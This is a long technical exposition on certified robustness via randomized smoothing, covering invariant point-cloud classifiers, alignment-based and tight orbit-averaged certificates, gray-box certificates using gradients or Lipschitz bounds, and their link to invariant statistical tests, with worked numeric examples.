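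The certificate remains valid despite this failure. Every matching and rotation that a program returns is a member of the group, so the distance it achieves is an upper bound on the alignment distance. If this bound is below r, then some transformation takes X' into the ball and the theorem applies. If the bound is r or more, X' may still lie in the certified region, but the program does not certify it. Schuchardt and Günnemann therefore describe certification with approximate registration as sound but not optimal.

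Running the method from several starting rotations and keeping the smallest distance recovers some of these inputs. For the rectangle, starting with the long sides aligned is enough. The method can still fail on more complicated shapes. In *Linearly Converging Quasi Branch and Bound Algorithms for Global Rigid Registration*, Dym and Kovalsky (2019) compared a global search with a local method that starts by aligning the principal axes, using ten nearly symmetric spider monkey teeth with 200 points each. The global search found closer alignments but took two to five minutes, compared with about three seconds for the local method.

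Many registration programs do not give a valid upper bound because they match each point to its closest point in the other cloud. Several points can then share a target, and the result can be smaller than the alignment distance. Dym and Kovalsky treat this kind of matching as a separate problem, suited to partial scans. For example, if X has the points (0, 0) and (1, 0) and both points of X' lie at (0, 0), every point of X' coincides with a point of X, so the closest-point distance is 0. But no reordering brings X' closer to X than 1. Such a program can still provide a candidate rotation, provided that the Hungarian algorithm then computes the distance at that rotation.

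Schuchardt and Günnemann wrote in 2022 that the joint problem has no efficiently computable solution. For planar clouds there now is one. Bhattacharjee, Campbell and Shome (2026), in *Rubix*, solve it exactly in a number of operations that grows as N⁵. They write the centred points as complex numbers x_n and x'_n and describe each matching σ by the single number

z_σ = Σ x̄_n x'_σ(n),

where the bar denotes the complex conjugate. After the best rotation, the squared distance for that matching is ||X||² + ||X'||² − 2|z_σ|, so the best matching is the one whose z_σ lies farthest from zero. The farthest of these N! numbers must be a corner of the polygon that encloses them all. The polygon has at most N(N − 1) corners, and the algorithm finds them by solving at most 2N(N − 1) assignment problems.

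The rectangle shows why the alternating method stops early. The method's first matching has z = 16, which is a corner of the polygon, and no other matching has a z that extends farther in that direction. The correct matching has |z| = 20, but its z lies in a perpendicular direction. The squared distance is 40 − 32 = 8 for the first matching and 40 − 40 = 0 for the correct one.

For 50 points the bound is 4,900 assignment problems, which is easily manageable. For 1,024 points it is about two million, but the polygon often has far fewer corners than the bound allows, and the program can skip corners that cannot be optimal. On pairs of outlines from the MPEG-7 shape collection, the method took 12 milliseconds on average.

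In three dimensions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues know of no comparable bound. Like Dym and Kovalsky, they use branch and bound, which divides the set of rotations into cells, calculates a lower bound on the distance in each, and discards the cells that cannot contain the best rotation. With 50 points per shape, Dym and Kovalsky needed 0.5 seconds in the plane and 6.5 seconds in space to reach an accuracy of 10⁻⁶ in the mean squared distance. Certification needs much less accuracy because it only has to determine whether the distance is below r. The search can stop as soon as it finds an alignment closer than r, or as soon as its lower bound reaches r, which proves that X' is outside the region.

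### The shape of the certified region

Rotations, reflections, translations and reorderings preserve distances, so aligning X' to X leaves the same distance between them as aligning X to X'. The region B̃ is therefore the union of the balls of radius r around the transformed copies of X, which make up its orbit.

For translations, the orbit extends to infinity in D directions, and so does the certified region. For two points on a line, we can draw the region in the plane, with the first point's position on one axis and the second's on the other. The ball around (0, 1) is a disc of radius 0.42, and the certified region is the infinite diagonal strip that the disc sweeps out. The strip contains every pair whose gap (second position minus first) is between about 0.4 and 1.6. The certificate doesn't limit where the pair lies, but it limits the change in the gap as strictly as before.

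Rotations leave ||X|| unchanged, so every input in the region has norm between ||X|| − r and ||X|| + r, and the region is bounded. For planar clouds, the orbit is a circle of radius ||X|| in the 2N-dimensional input space, and the region is a tube around it. For a single point at distance 2 from the origin, the tube is a ring between the radii 1.58 and 2.42, with about nineteen times the area of the original disc. For the three-point cloud, where ||X|| = 2.24, the ball covers rotations of up to 11 degrees, and the tube adds the rest.

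The tube is no thicker than the ball, however. Enlarging the three-point cloud by 20% moves it by 0.45, slightly more than the radius, and no rotation brings it closer, so the enlarged cloud lies outside the tube. The certified region is larger than the ball only because it follows the orbit. Whether the invariance of g justifies a thicker tube depends on whether the symmetry is a translation or a rotation.

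Permutations give a finite number of balls, one for each distinct reordering of X. The three-point cloud has six, which do not touch, so the certified volume is six times that of one ball. Swapping two points that are a distance a apart moves the matrix by √2·a, so the two balls overlap when a is below √2·r, here 0.60. In a cloud of 1,024 points scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1, most neighbouring points are much closer together than that, so many of the balls overlap and the certified volume is well below N! times that of one ball.

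## Gray-box certificates and the meaning of "tight"

The clean probability p and the invariance of g are enough to certify the tube around the orbit of X. Whether they are enough to certify a larger region depends on all the other classifiers with the same p and the same invariance.

Let H be the set of all classifiers that agree with everything known about g. Since g belongs to H, its probability p' of returning y* on noisy copies of X' satisfies

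p' ≥ min Pr[h(X' + E) = y*], with the minimum over all h in H,

where E is the Gaussian noise. If the minimum exceeds 1/2, then f returns y* at X'. If it is below 1/2, some classifier in H loses its majority for y* at X', and no argument from the known facts alone can certify that input. Schuchardt and Günnemann state their problem in this form. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, had already used an equivalent one, in which the certified region is the set of perturbations that are safe for every smoothed classifier matching the known facts.

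Each new fact removes classifiers from H. The minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower, so the certified region grows or, if the worst-case classifier is still in H, stays the same. For example, learning that g separates two classes by a hyperplane eliminates almost every member of H. But for σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8 the certified radius is still 0.42, because the worst-case classifier also has a hyperplane boundary.

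Certificates differ in how small they make H. A black-box certificate uses only p, so H contains every classifier that returns y* with probability at least p at X. A white-box certificate uses the network's weights, so H contains only g. Gray-box certificates lie between the two, using p and some structural fact. More knowledge does not always give a better certificate in practice, because the bound can be hard to compute. Exact verification is NP-complete even for ordinary ReLU networks, a result covered in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026). Most white-box methods therefore solve a relaxed problem, and their bounds can be loose even though they start from complete information.

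A certificate is tight if it solves the minimisation exactly. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the Gaussian radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is tight for the black-box set, but it need not be tight once we know more about g.

### What tightness depends on

A tight certificate can fall far short of the true robustness of g. For example, for the one-dimensional classifier that returns class B only in a small interval around 0, the tight radius at the input 0 is 0.42, but the true radius of g there is infinite.

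A certificate is also tight only for a given noise distribution. If the input is a single number, we can replace the Gaussian noise with uniform noise that has the same standard deviation of 0.5 and spans an interval of length 1.73. A shift by s moves a share s/1.73 of the noisy copies out of the original interval, so p' can drop by at most that share. If p is still 0.8, the certified radius is 0.3 × 1.73 = 0.52, which is larger than the tight Gaussian radius. For a cloud of 1,024 points in space, the uniform radius is only 0.011, smaller than the Gaussian one, because an attacker can shift all 3,072 coordinates slightly and the drops in p' add up. Mohapatra and colleagues describe the same pattern for images, where Gaussian noise works well against attacks of limited Euclidean length and uniform noise works well against attacks with a limited sum of absolute changes.

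The minimisation assumes that p is known exactly, but a program has only a lower confidence bound estimated from samples. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that this makes the radius conservative. Adding a fact never lowers the exact minimum, but it can lower the radius that a program computes from a fixed number of samples. For example, the sharper radius that also uses the runner-up probability q needs confidence bounds for several classes, which must share the allowed failure probability α. On ImageNet, the standard correction gives each of the 1,000 classes a thousandth of α. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reduce the resulting loss in radius by merging unlikely classes, which usually leaves three to five groups. In their ImageNet experiment, the simple formula was still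 the better choice at small radii, as was the sharper one with the standard correction at large radii.

### The gradient of the class probability

Although g's output jumps from one class to another, the probability that g returns y* on noisy copies of the input varies smoothly with the input. The gradient of this probability at X gives the direction and rate of its fastest increase. Computing the gradient doesn't require the network's weights, because it equals the average of the noise matrices for which g returns y*, counting all others as zero, divided by σ². Mohapatra and colleagues therefore call their setting black-box, while Schuchardt and Günnemann list the resulting certificates among the gray-box ones.

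The gradient matters because the flat worst-case classifier has the steepest gradient possible for its p. Its norm is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density, or 0.56 in the running example. If the gradient of g is smaller, the flat classifier drops out of H. Mohapatra and colleagues solved the new minimisation at about the same time as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*. The new worst-case classifier returns y* in a slab between two parallel planes, and the bound is

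p' ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p + a) − ||Δ||/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − ||Δ||/σ).

Here a is the probability that a noisy copy of X falls beyond the plane on the side away from X'. It solves φ(Φ⁻¹(p + a)) − φ(Φ⁻¹(a)) = σG, where G is the norm of the gradient. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8:

| Gradient norm G | Probability a | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56, the largest possible | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.28 | 0.046 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.63 |

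With a zero gradient, the other classes' probability of 0.2 splits into equal halves on opposite sides of X. An attacker who moves in one direction approaches only one half, so the radius is almost the one for p = 0.9, which is 0.64. Levine and colleagues regard this as a fundamental negative result because the bound is tight, so no other use of the gradient norm can improve it.

At the input 0, the interval classifier's gradient is zero by symmetry. Using this raises its certified radius from 0.42 to 0.63, but its true radius is infinite. A certificate based only on p and the gradient cannot do better, because the slab classifier has the same p and gradient and changes its answer at 0.63. The second derivative would distinguish the two, since the probability of A has a minimum at 0 for the interval classifier and a maximum there for the slab classifier. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that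 all the derivatives at X together determine the smoothed probability everywhere, so a certificate that used them all would find every input at which p' exceeds 1/2.

However, Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that a useful estimate of the full gradient would take about 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, as many as a cloud of 1,024 points in space. Estimating only the gradient's norm takes fewer. With 200,000 samples per picture, their certificate increased the certified Euclidean radius only marginally. It improved more against attacks on only the red channel, because the certified region is no longer a ball and extends farther in some directions.

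Levine and colleagues needed 10 million samples to see significant gains even on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. They therefore also propose evaluating g at both X + E and X − E. If the two answers are wrong together, the noisy copies with other answers lie on opposite sides and one perturbation cannot approach them all, whereas if they are rarely wrong together, those copies lie mostly on one side. The number of samples needed does not grow with the input dimension. The method gave modest improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mostly for pictures with small radii, and most clearly with a million samples.

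### Receptive fields and message passing

A graph neural network classifies each node of a graph, such as each paper in a citation network, from the features of nearby nodes. A network with k layers uses only nodes at most k steps away, which form the node's receptive field. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to count how many predictions are guaranteed to survive a single attack on the whole graph.

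Suppose three nodes have separate receptive fields, and the guarantee for each fails once an attacker changes four features in its field. An attacker with ten changes could overturn any one of the predictions, so none of the nodes can be certified individually. But overturning all three would take twelve changes, so at least one prediction must stay the same. If the three fields were identical, the same four changes could overturn all three. In general, the certificate finds the attacker's best way of distributing the changes with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers.

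On the Citeseer citation graph, the average number of feature deletions that the certificate tolerates rose from 7.18 to 351.73. The guarantee for each node is unchanged, and the gain comes entirely from requiring the attacker to use one graph against all nodes. The integer program is tight given the smoothed class probabilities and the receptive fields. The experiments use a faster relaxation that allows fractional changes, which is still valid but may be weaker. If the attacker may also add edges, any node can enter any two-layer receptive field and the advantage disappears. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, extend the idea to models that use the whole input but depend mostly on nearby parts. They add less noise to the parts that matter most for each output, and recover the receptive-field certificate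 as a special case.

*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) uses the way information travels between nodes. It deletes each edge with one probability and hides all of a node's features with another, instead of adding Gaussian noise. An attacker who controls a node can influence a prediction only if the node's features remain visible and a path to the target survives. Let δ be the probability that at least one message from an attacked node reaches the target. The probability of each class can then change by at most δ, so the prediction is safe if p − δ > q + δ, where p and q are the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up.

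For a node two steps away with a single path to the target, an edge deletion probability of 0.31 and a hiding probability of 0.794 give δ = 0.69² × 0.206 = 0.098. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the prediction is guaranteed not to change as long as δ is below 0.3. The guarantee therefore holds if an attacker changes all the features of three such nodes in any way (δ = 0.27), but not four (δ = 0.34).

This certificate is not tight because it assumes that any message that gets through changes the prediction, and no value of p lets it certify an attack with δ of one half or more. It is still useful, since earlier smoothing certificates for graphs covered only a few changed features. It also needs fewer samples. On the Cora-ML citation graph, 2,000 samples were enough and took 17 seconds, whereas the earlier method used a million and took up to 25 minutes.

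### Lipschitz bounds on the base classifier

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. Brau and colleagues explain that smoothing already ensures that Φ⁻¹(p) is 1/σ-Lipschitz for any g, which again gives the radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

A Lipschitz bound on the base classifier is additional information. It cannot apply to g's class labels, which jump, so we smooth the network's score for y*, a number between 0 and 1, and p becomes the average score. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of a single class score. The simplest certificate works because averaging over noise does not increase L. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) divides the smoothed classifier's margin by √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the base classifier, which for two classes gives a radius of (p − 1/2)/L. With L = 1, the radius is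 0.30, smaller than the 0.42 from noise alone.

Combining the two facts gives a stronger certificate than either does alone. The flat worst-case classifier drops from 1 to 0 at a plane, which a finite L forbids. The worst case is instead a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 with slope L. Any other permitted score with the same average around X cannot be higher than the ramp where the ramp equals 1, cannot be lower where it equals 0, and cannot fall faster in between. It is therefore at or below the ramp on the near side and at or above it on the far side. Noise around X' puts more weight on the far side than noise around X does, so the other score's average around X' is at least as high as the ramp's.

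The ramp averages 1/2 when X' lies at its centre. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, this gives a radius of 0.49 with L = 1 and 0.425 with L = 4, compared with 0.421 without the bound. For σ = 0.12 and L = 4, the bound increases the radius from 0.101 to 0.119. The bound helps when the ramp is wide relative to the noise. Delattre and colleagues use the same ramp to bound how fast the smoothed score can change, and find that the gain shrinks as p approaches 1.

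The main difficulty is finding an L that is both valid and useful. Multiplying the bounds of the individual layers always gives a valid L, but for a standard 110-layer network trained with noise of σ = 0.5, Delattre and colleagues obtained about 10 billion, which makes the ramp practically a step. Searching near individual inputs for the largest slope gave 19, but a search can miss steeper places, so 19 is not a proven bound. For a network designed to have a small constant, the product was 6 and the searched value was 4.8. The improved accuracies they report use the searched values, and they describe these results as approximations that explain the gap between certified and observed robustness.

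If L is too small, H excludes g itself and the certificate is wrong. Brau and colleagues warn that ordinary software can produce such an L, because a common method for computing a layer's bound approaches the true value from below and may stop too early. Standard attention layers have no finite L.

### Knowledge about the inputs

Some systems discard certain noisy copies before voting, such as those that violate a physical constraint or on which the network has low confidence. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies this case with a fixed rule for which noisy inputs to keep and no special assumptions about the classifier. In the minimisation, the rule changes the distribution of the counted noisy copies but leaves H unchanged.

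Using the vote among the retained copies in the usual formula can give a false certificate, because moving the input also changes how many copies the rule retains. In one of their examples, the input is a number, σ = 1, and the rule keeps only noisy copies below −1, which get label 0, and those above 1, which get label 1. At the input −0.1, label 0 has 57.6% of the retained votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. When the rejected copies are counted as well, label 0 has probability 0.184, label 1 has 0.136, and the radius is exactly 0.1.

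If the retained set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the usual formula remains valid for the retained votes. For arbitrary sets, Khilji and colleagues prove that the shares of the retained votes alone cannot guarantee any positive radius. Applying a fixed operation to every noisy copy, such as centring it, causes no such problem. A program that counted only noisy clouds with unambiguous principal axes would need the corrected calculation.

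### What sets invariance apart

Invariance adds the constraint h(t∘Z) = h(Z) for every transformation t in the group and every input Z. This requires the same output for inputs that may be arbitrarily far apart, which is why the certified region for translations can extend to infinity. By contrast, the gradient describes the smoothed classifier at X, and a Lipschitz bound is informative mainly about inputs close together.

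The constraint is also exact, and the architecture guarantees it for any weights. It therefore needs no samples and uses none of the failure probability α, so p is still the only quantity to estimate. The constraint doesn't require g to be continuous either. The scores of EnsPointNet can jump where two principal axes are equally long, so no finite Lipschitz constant covers the whole input space, but the network is still invariant on almost every noisy copy. The assumed group must be right, because assuming reflection invariance for AttnPointNet would exclude the actual network from H.

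The orbit-based certificate is a gray-box certificate, but its proof does not solve the minimisation over invariant classifiers. Solving it exactly certifies at least as large a region. If X' = t∘Z for some Z in the ball around X, every invariant classifier returns y* with the same probability on noisy copies of X' and Z, so the minimum at X' also exceeds 1/2. Schuchardt and Günnemann solved the minimisation for translations, where it certifies the same region as alignment, and for rotations in two and three dimensions, where it certifies a larger one.

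## The tight certificate for invariant classifiers, and translations

An invariant classifier assigns one class to each orbit, so finding the worst such classifier means deciding which orbits get the class y*. Schuchardt and Günnemann pick one cloud to represent each orbit, work out how the noisy copies are distributed over these representatives, and apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to that distribution. This gives a tight certificate, the strongest that follows from p and the invariance.

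### One representative per orbit

A canonical map γ sends every cloud Z to a representative γ(Z) in its orbit, and this representative is the same for all members of the orbit. Each symmetry has simple canonical maps.

| Symmetry | A possible representative |
|---|---|
| Sign flip of a single number z | The absolute value of z |
| Translations | The cloud shifted so that its first point is at the origin |
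| Rotations in the plane | The cloud turned so that its first point lies on the positive horizontal axis |
| Permutations | The cloud with its rows sorted |

The map serves only the proof. The classifier g never runs it, so it does not matter that some of these rules are discontinuous.

Invariance requires h(Z) = h(Z') for every pair of clouds in the same orbit. This is equivalent to h(Z) = h(γ(Z)) for every Z. If h is invariant, the second condition holds because γ(Z) lies in the orbit of Z. Conversely, suppose the second condition holds. If Z and Z' share an orbit, they have the same representative, so h(Z) = h(γ(Z)) = h(γ(Z')) = h(Z').

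We can therefore choose h freely on the representatives and give every other cloud the answer of its representative. The result is always invariant, and every invariant classifier arises in this way. Lemma 1 of the 2022 paper states the consequence: the smallest p' among invariant classifiers equals

min Pr[h(γ(X' + E)) = y*], over all functions h with Pr[h(γ(X + E)) = y*] ≥ p.

This is the black-box problem with a random representative in place of a random cloud. Let ν and ν' be the densities of the representatives of noisy copies of X and X'. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst-case classifier returns y* where ν'/ν is at most a threshold κ, with κ chosen so that y* has probability p at X.

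To find ν, we write each cloud as a representative and the transformation that maps the representative to the cloud, then sum the Gaussian density over the transformations. With a sign flip, the representative 1.5 comes from both z = 1.5 and z = −1.5, so its density is the sum of the Gaussian densities at these two points. With planar rotations, we integrate over the angle. The change of variables also introduces a factor equal to the first point's distance from the origin, as in polar coordinates, but this factor is the same for X and X' and cancels in the ratio ν'/ν.

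### The orbit-averaged density

The general result, Theorem 3 of the paper, expresses the ratio without any reference to representatives. Let μ_X be the density of noisy copies of X, and define the orbit-averaged density

β_X(Z) = ∫ μ_X(t∘Z) dη(t), with the integral over all t in the group.

Here η is a right Haar measure, which assigns a size to each set of transformations in such a way that the size stays the same when we combine every member t with a fixed s to get t·s. For planar rotations it is the ordinary length of an interval of angles, for translations it is the ordinary volume of a set of shift vectors, and for a finite group it counts the elements. The worst-case invariant classifier returns y* exactly where

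β_X'(Z) / β_X(Z) ≤ κ.

Replacing Z by s∘Z leaves β_X unchanged, because t·s runs through the whole group as t does. The classifier is therefore invariant. It belongs to the set H of classifiers consistent with the known facts, so the bound is tight.

For finite groups and rotations there is a shorter proof, which *On likelihood ratio tests* (Lehmann, 2006) gives for statistical tests. Let S be the region where an invariant classifier returns y*. Each t maps S onto itself and preserves volume, so the integral of μ_X(t∘Z) over S is the same for every t. Every invariant region therefore has the same probability under μ_X as under the density averaged over the group. The exchange argument for the black-box certificate then applies unchanged to the averaged densities. This proof works for rotations in any dimension, whereas Theorem 3 covers two and three. It does not work for translations, because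 the set of all shifts has infinite volume and an average over it does not exist.

Since the noise is symmetric, moving Z by t has the same effect on the density as moving X by t⁻¹. For rotations, β_X is therefore proportional to the density of noisy copies of a randomly rotated X. An invariant classifier gives every member of an orbit the same label, so it has to separate noise around the orbit of X from noise around the orbit of X'. If X' lies on the orbit of X, the two averages are equal and p' = p.

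Schuchardt and Günnemann write the average in a shorter form, with exp(⟨t∘Z, X⟩/σ²) in place of the Gaussian density. It comes from expanding the exponent:

−||t∘Z − X||²/(2σ²) = ( ⟨t∘Z, X⟩ − ||t∘Z||²/2 − ||X||²/2 ) / σ².

The last term does not depend on Z, so the threshold κ can absorb it. For rotations, ||t∘Z|| equals ||Z||, so the middle term cancels in the ratio and the short form is correct.

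The middle term cannot be dropped for translations, although Theorem 3 includes them. A shift by b changes the norm of the cloud, and without the middle term the integrand need not become small for long shifts. For a single point on a line with X = 1, Z = 0 and σ = 1, the integrand without that term is exp(b), whose integral over all b is infinite. The full density is exp(−(b − 1)²/2), up to a constant factor, and its integral is 2.51. Without the middle term, the integral diverges for every X and Z, so the ratio in Theorem 3 is undefined for translations unless one uses the full density. The paper's certificate for translations, Theorem 4, is still correct because its proof integrates the full density.

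### The smallest case: a sign flip

Suppose the input is a single number and g(z) = g(−z) for every z. The group consists of the identity and the sign flip. Let the clean input be X = 0, which the sign flip leaves unchanged, and let X' = δ.

The orbit-averaged density of X is the Gaussian around 0. That of X' is the average of the Gaussians around δ and −δ. Their ratio is

β_X'(z)/β_X(z) = exp(−δ²/(2σ²)) · cosh(δz/σ²),

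where cosh(a) is the average of exp(a) and exp(−a). The ratio grows with |z|, so the worst-case classifier returns y* when |z| ≤ c. For p = 0.8, a noisy copy of 0 must land outside this interval with probability 0.1 on each side, which gives c = σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28σ.

At X' = δ the worst-case classifier returns y* with probability

p' = Φ((c − δ)/σ) − Φ((−c − δ)/σ).

For δ = σ this probability is 0.60, whereas the black-box bound is 0.44. The tight radius is 1.27σ, where the probability reaches one half. The black-box radius is 0.84σ. The orbit-based certificate gives the same radius as the black-box one, because the interval from −0.84σ to 0.84σ is its own mirror image.

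For σ = 0.5 the tight radius is 0.63, the same as for a classifier whose class probability has zero gradient. The radii are equal because symmetry forces the gradient at 0 to be zero, and the worst-case classifier for a zero gradient is itself symmetric, since it returns y* on an interval centred at 0. In both cases, a perturbation moves the input toward only half of the region where the classifier returns another class.

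The gain depends on where X lies. The black-box radius depends only on p and σ, but the orbit-averaged density also depends on how far X is from its mirror image. For p = 0.8:

| Clean input X | Orbit-based region | Tight region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.84σ to 0.84σ | −1.27σ to 1.27σ |
| 0.5σ | −1.34σ to 1.34σ | −1.43σ to 1.43σ |
| σ | 0.16σ to 1.84σ, and its mirror image | −1.85σ to 1.85σ |
| 2σ | 1.16σ to 2.84σ, and its mirror image | 1.13σ to 2.84σ, and its mirror image |

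At X = σ, the tight certificate mainly adds the region around 0 that the orbit-based certificate misses. At X = 2σ, the two are almost the same, because noise around 2σ and noise around −2σ hardly overlap, so near either centre the classifier can behave almost like an unconstrained one.

### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians had solved this minimisation long before anyone used it for certificates. A classifier can be treated as a test of whether the noise is centred at X or at X', where any answer other than y* counts as deciding for X'. The test has a false alarm probability of at most 1 − p, and its power, the probability of detecting X', is 1 − p'. The worst-case invariant classifier minimises p', so it is the most powerful invariant test.

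The statistical counterpart of a canonical map is a maximal invariant, a quantity that is constant on each orbit and differs between orbits (Ramírez, Vía and colleagues, 2012, *Locally Most Powerful Invariant Tests for Correlation and Sphericity of Gaussian Vectors*). For the sign flip, both |z| and z² are maximal invariants. Koehn (1970), in *Global Cross Sections and the Densities of Maximal Invariants*, found the density of a maximal invariant in much the same way as the 2022 paper, by taking a set that meets each orbit in essentially one point and integrating over the group.

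With Wijsman's theorem, one can compute the ratio of the maximal invariant's two densities without finding the invariant itself, by integrating each original density over the group and dividing. In general the integrand includes a factor for how much each transformation stretches volume, but this factor is 1 for distance-preserving maps and reorderings, so the ratio is β_X'/β_X. According to Ramírez and colleagues, Charles Stein first proposed integrating over the group, and Robert Wijsman and others later worked out when it is valid. *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022) notes that the ratio does not depend on the choice of maximal invariant. Every choice of representatives therefore gives the same certificate.

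The theorem requires a condition on the group that Wijsman (1985) calls proper action in *Proper Action in Steps, with Application to Density Ratios of Maximal Invariants*. Roughly, for any two bounded sets of inputs, the transformations that make one overlap the other must form a bounded set. Translations satisfy this condition because only shifts of limited length can make one bounded set overlap another. Rotations and finite groups satisfy it automatically.

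Certification is easier than many of the testing problems for which statisticians developed these tools, because both X and X' are known. When Ramírez and colleagues test whether several Gaussian signals are correlated, the ratio still depends on unknown parameters. No single invariant test is best for all values of those parameters, so they look for one that is optimal when the two hypotheses are close. The drawback of certification is that each X' has a different worst-case classifier.

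Lehmann also gives a reason to average over the group. A common alternative keeps only the largest term of the sum, so the test compares the best explanation of the data under each hypothesis. This test is also invariant, but Lehmann proves that the averaged test is at least as powerful. In one example, the null hypothesis is the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and the alternatives are an increasing concave density on that interval and its mirror image. For a single observation, the test that uses the larger of the two densities has the lowest power of all symmetric tests with the same false alarm rate, and its power is below that rate.

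A certificate based on the largest term could therefore certify inputs where g can change its answer, because it would compute p' for an invariant classifier that might not be the worst one. For the sign flip, both ratios grow with |z|, so the two tests agree. The orbit-based certificate also uses a single best transformation, but it is valid because it applies the black-box bound, which holds for every classifier, to an aligned copy of X'.

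### Translations: alignment is already the best possible

For translations, the centred cloud is the most convenient representative. Write Z̃ for Z with its average row z̄ subtracted from every row, and define X̃, x̄ and Δ̃ in the same way. Then

||Z + 1bᵀ − X||² = ||Z̃ − X̃||² + N||z̄ + b − x̄||².

There is no cross term because the rows of Z̃ − X̃ sum to zero. Integrating the Gaussian density over all shifts b turns the last term into a constant that is the same for every X and Z. What remains is

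β_X(Z) = C · exp( −||Z̃ − X̃||²/(2σ²) ).

This is again a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, now on the space of centred clouds. Its centre moves from X̃ to X̃ + Δ̃ under the attack, so the derivation of the black-box certificate applies with Δ̃ in place of Δ. It gives Theorem 4:

p' ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ||Δ̃||/σ ).

By the theorem, the right-hand side is the exact minimum over translation-invariant classifiers. It exceeds one half when ||Δ̃|| < σΦ⁻¹(p). Since ||Δ̃|| is the alignment distance for translations, the certified region is exactly that of the orbit-based certificate.

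Schuchardt and Günnemann instead shift the first point to the origin. This complicates the algebra because every other point also includes the first point's noise. Within each column, the remaining N − 1 entries have variance 2σ² and covariance σ² with one another. Measuring the perturbation relative to this correlated noise again amounts to subtracting the average, so the bound is the same.

For two points on a line, X = (0, 1) and X' = (5, 6.2), only the gap between the points matters. The noise in the gap has standard deviation √2·σ, or 0.71 for σ = 0.5. With p = 0.8, the worst-case classifier returns y* when the gap of the noisy copy is at most 1 + 0.842 × 0.71 = 1.60. The gap of X' is 1.2, so y* has probability Φ((1.60 − 1.2)/0.71) = 0.71 there. The formula gives the same number from ||Δ̃|| = 0.14. If the attacker widens the gap beyond 1.60, the smoothed prediction changes. This classifier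 is invariant to translation and returns y* with probability 0.8 at X, so no certificate based only on these two facts can extend past that gap.

A second proof of tightness shows when alignment is enough. Let Δ̃ be the perturbation that remains after aligning X' to X. The black-box worst case for Δ̃ is the flat classifier that returns y* when ⟨Z − X, Δ̃⟩ is below a threshold. Adding b to every row of Z changes this inner product by the dot product of b and the sum of the rows of Δ̃, which is zero after alignment. The flat classifier is therefore translation-invariant and belongs to H, so the black-box bound at the aligned input cannot be improved.

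In the sign-flip example, the flat classifier returns y* when z ≤ 0.84σ. This region is not symmetric, so the invariance constraint excludes the classifier. The minimum then strictly increases, because only likelihood-ratio classifiers attain the unconstrained minimum, up to changes on a set of probability zero. In general, alignment is optimal for a given X' exactly when the flat classifier for the aligned perturbation has the symmetry.

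If g is invariant to both translations and rotations, integrating out the translation first leaves only a rotation problem for the centred point clouds. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that centring X and X' and then using the tight rotation certificate is optimal for the combined group.

### Reflections and permutations

Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) leave tight certificates for reflections and permutations open, although they think their method could conceivably apply. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites their work as the gray-box extension of smoothing, and no tight certificate for either symmetry seems to have appeared since. However, the averaging proof covers both and leads to explicit formulas that are not in the 2022 paper.

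Every distance-preserving map that fixes the origin is either a rotation or a fixed reflection M followed by a rotation. The orbit-averaged density for rotations and reflections is therefore the average of two rotation averages, one at Z and one at M∘Z. Including reflections thus adds only one more rotation integral per density when evaluating the worst-case classifier. On a line, the only rotation is the identity, and the formula reduces to the one for sign flips.

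For permutations the average is a sum over all N! orders of the rows. Reordering preserves the norm, so the short form is valid. Write Z_m for the m-th row of Z and X_n for the n-th row of X, and let K be the N × N matrix with entries

K_mn = exp( ⟨Z_m, X_n⟩/σ² ).

Each order pairs every row of Z with a different row of X, and contributes the product of the N matching entries of K. The sum of these products is the permanent of K, which is the determinant with every minus sign replaced by a plus. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. With K' built from X' in the same way, the worst-case permutation-invariant classifier returns y* where

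perm(K') / perm(K) ≤ κ.

Row operations make determinants fast to compute, but permanents have no such shortcut. Ryser's formula, a standard exact method, takes roughly N·2ᴺ operations, which is about 20 million for 20 points and a 312-digit number for 1,024 points. The certificate would also need the ratio for thousands of noisy copies of both X and X'. Alignment avoids this computation because it needs only the largest term of such a sum, which the Hungarian algorithm finds quickly.

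Randomized algorithms can approximate the permanent of a matrix with positive entries, but an inaccurate permanent defines a different classifier from the worst one, so the certificate could be false unless the calculation allows for the error. This is riskier than approximating the alignment, where a poor result only weakens the orbit-based certificate.

With two points on a line, the permutation problem reduces to the sign flip. Swapping the points leaves their sum unchanged and reverses the sign of (z₂ − z₁)/√2, whose noise has standard deviation σ. Suppose both points of X lie at 0 and the attacker moves them to −a and a, so that ||Δ|| = √2·a. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the orbit-based certificate covers this attack up to a = 0.30 and the tight one up to a = 0.45. If the attacker instead shifts both points by the same amount, the flat classifier depends only on their sum. It is therefore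 already permutation-invariant, and the tight certificate gives no improvement.

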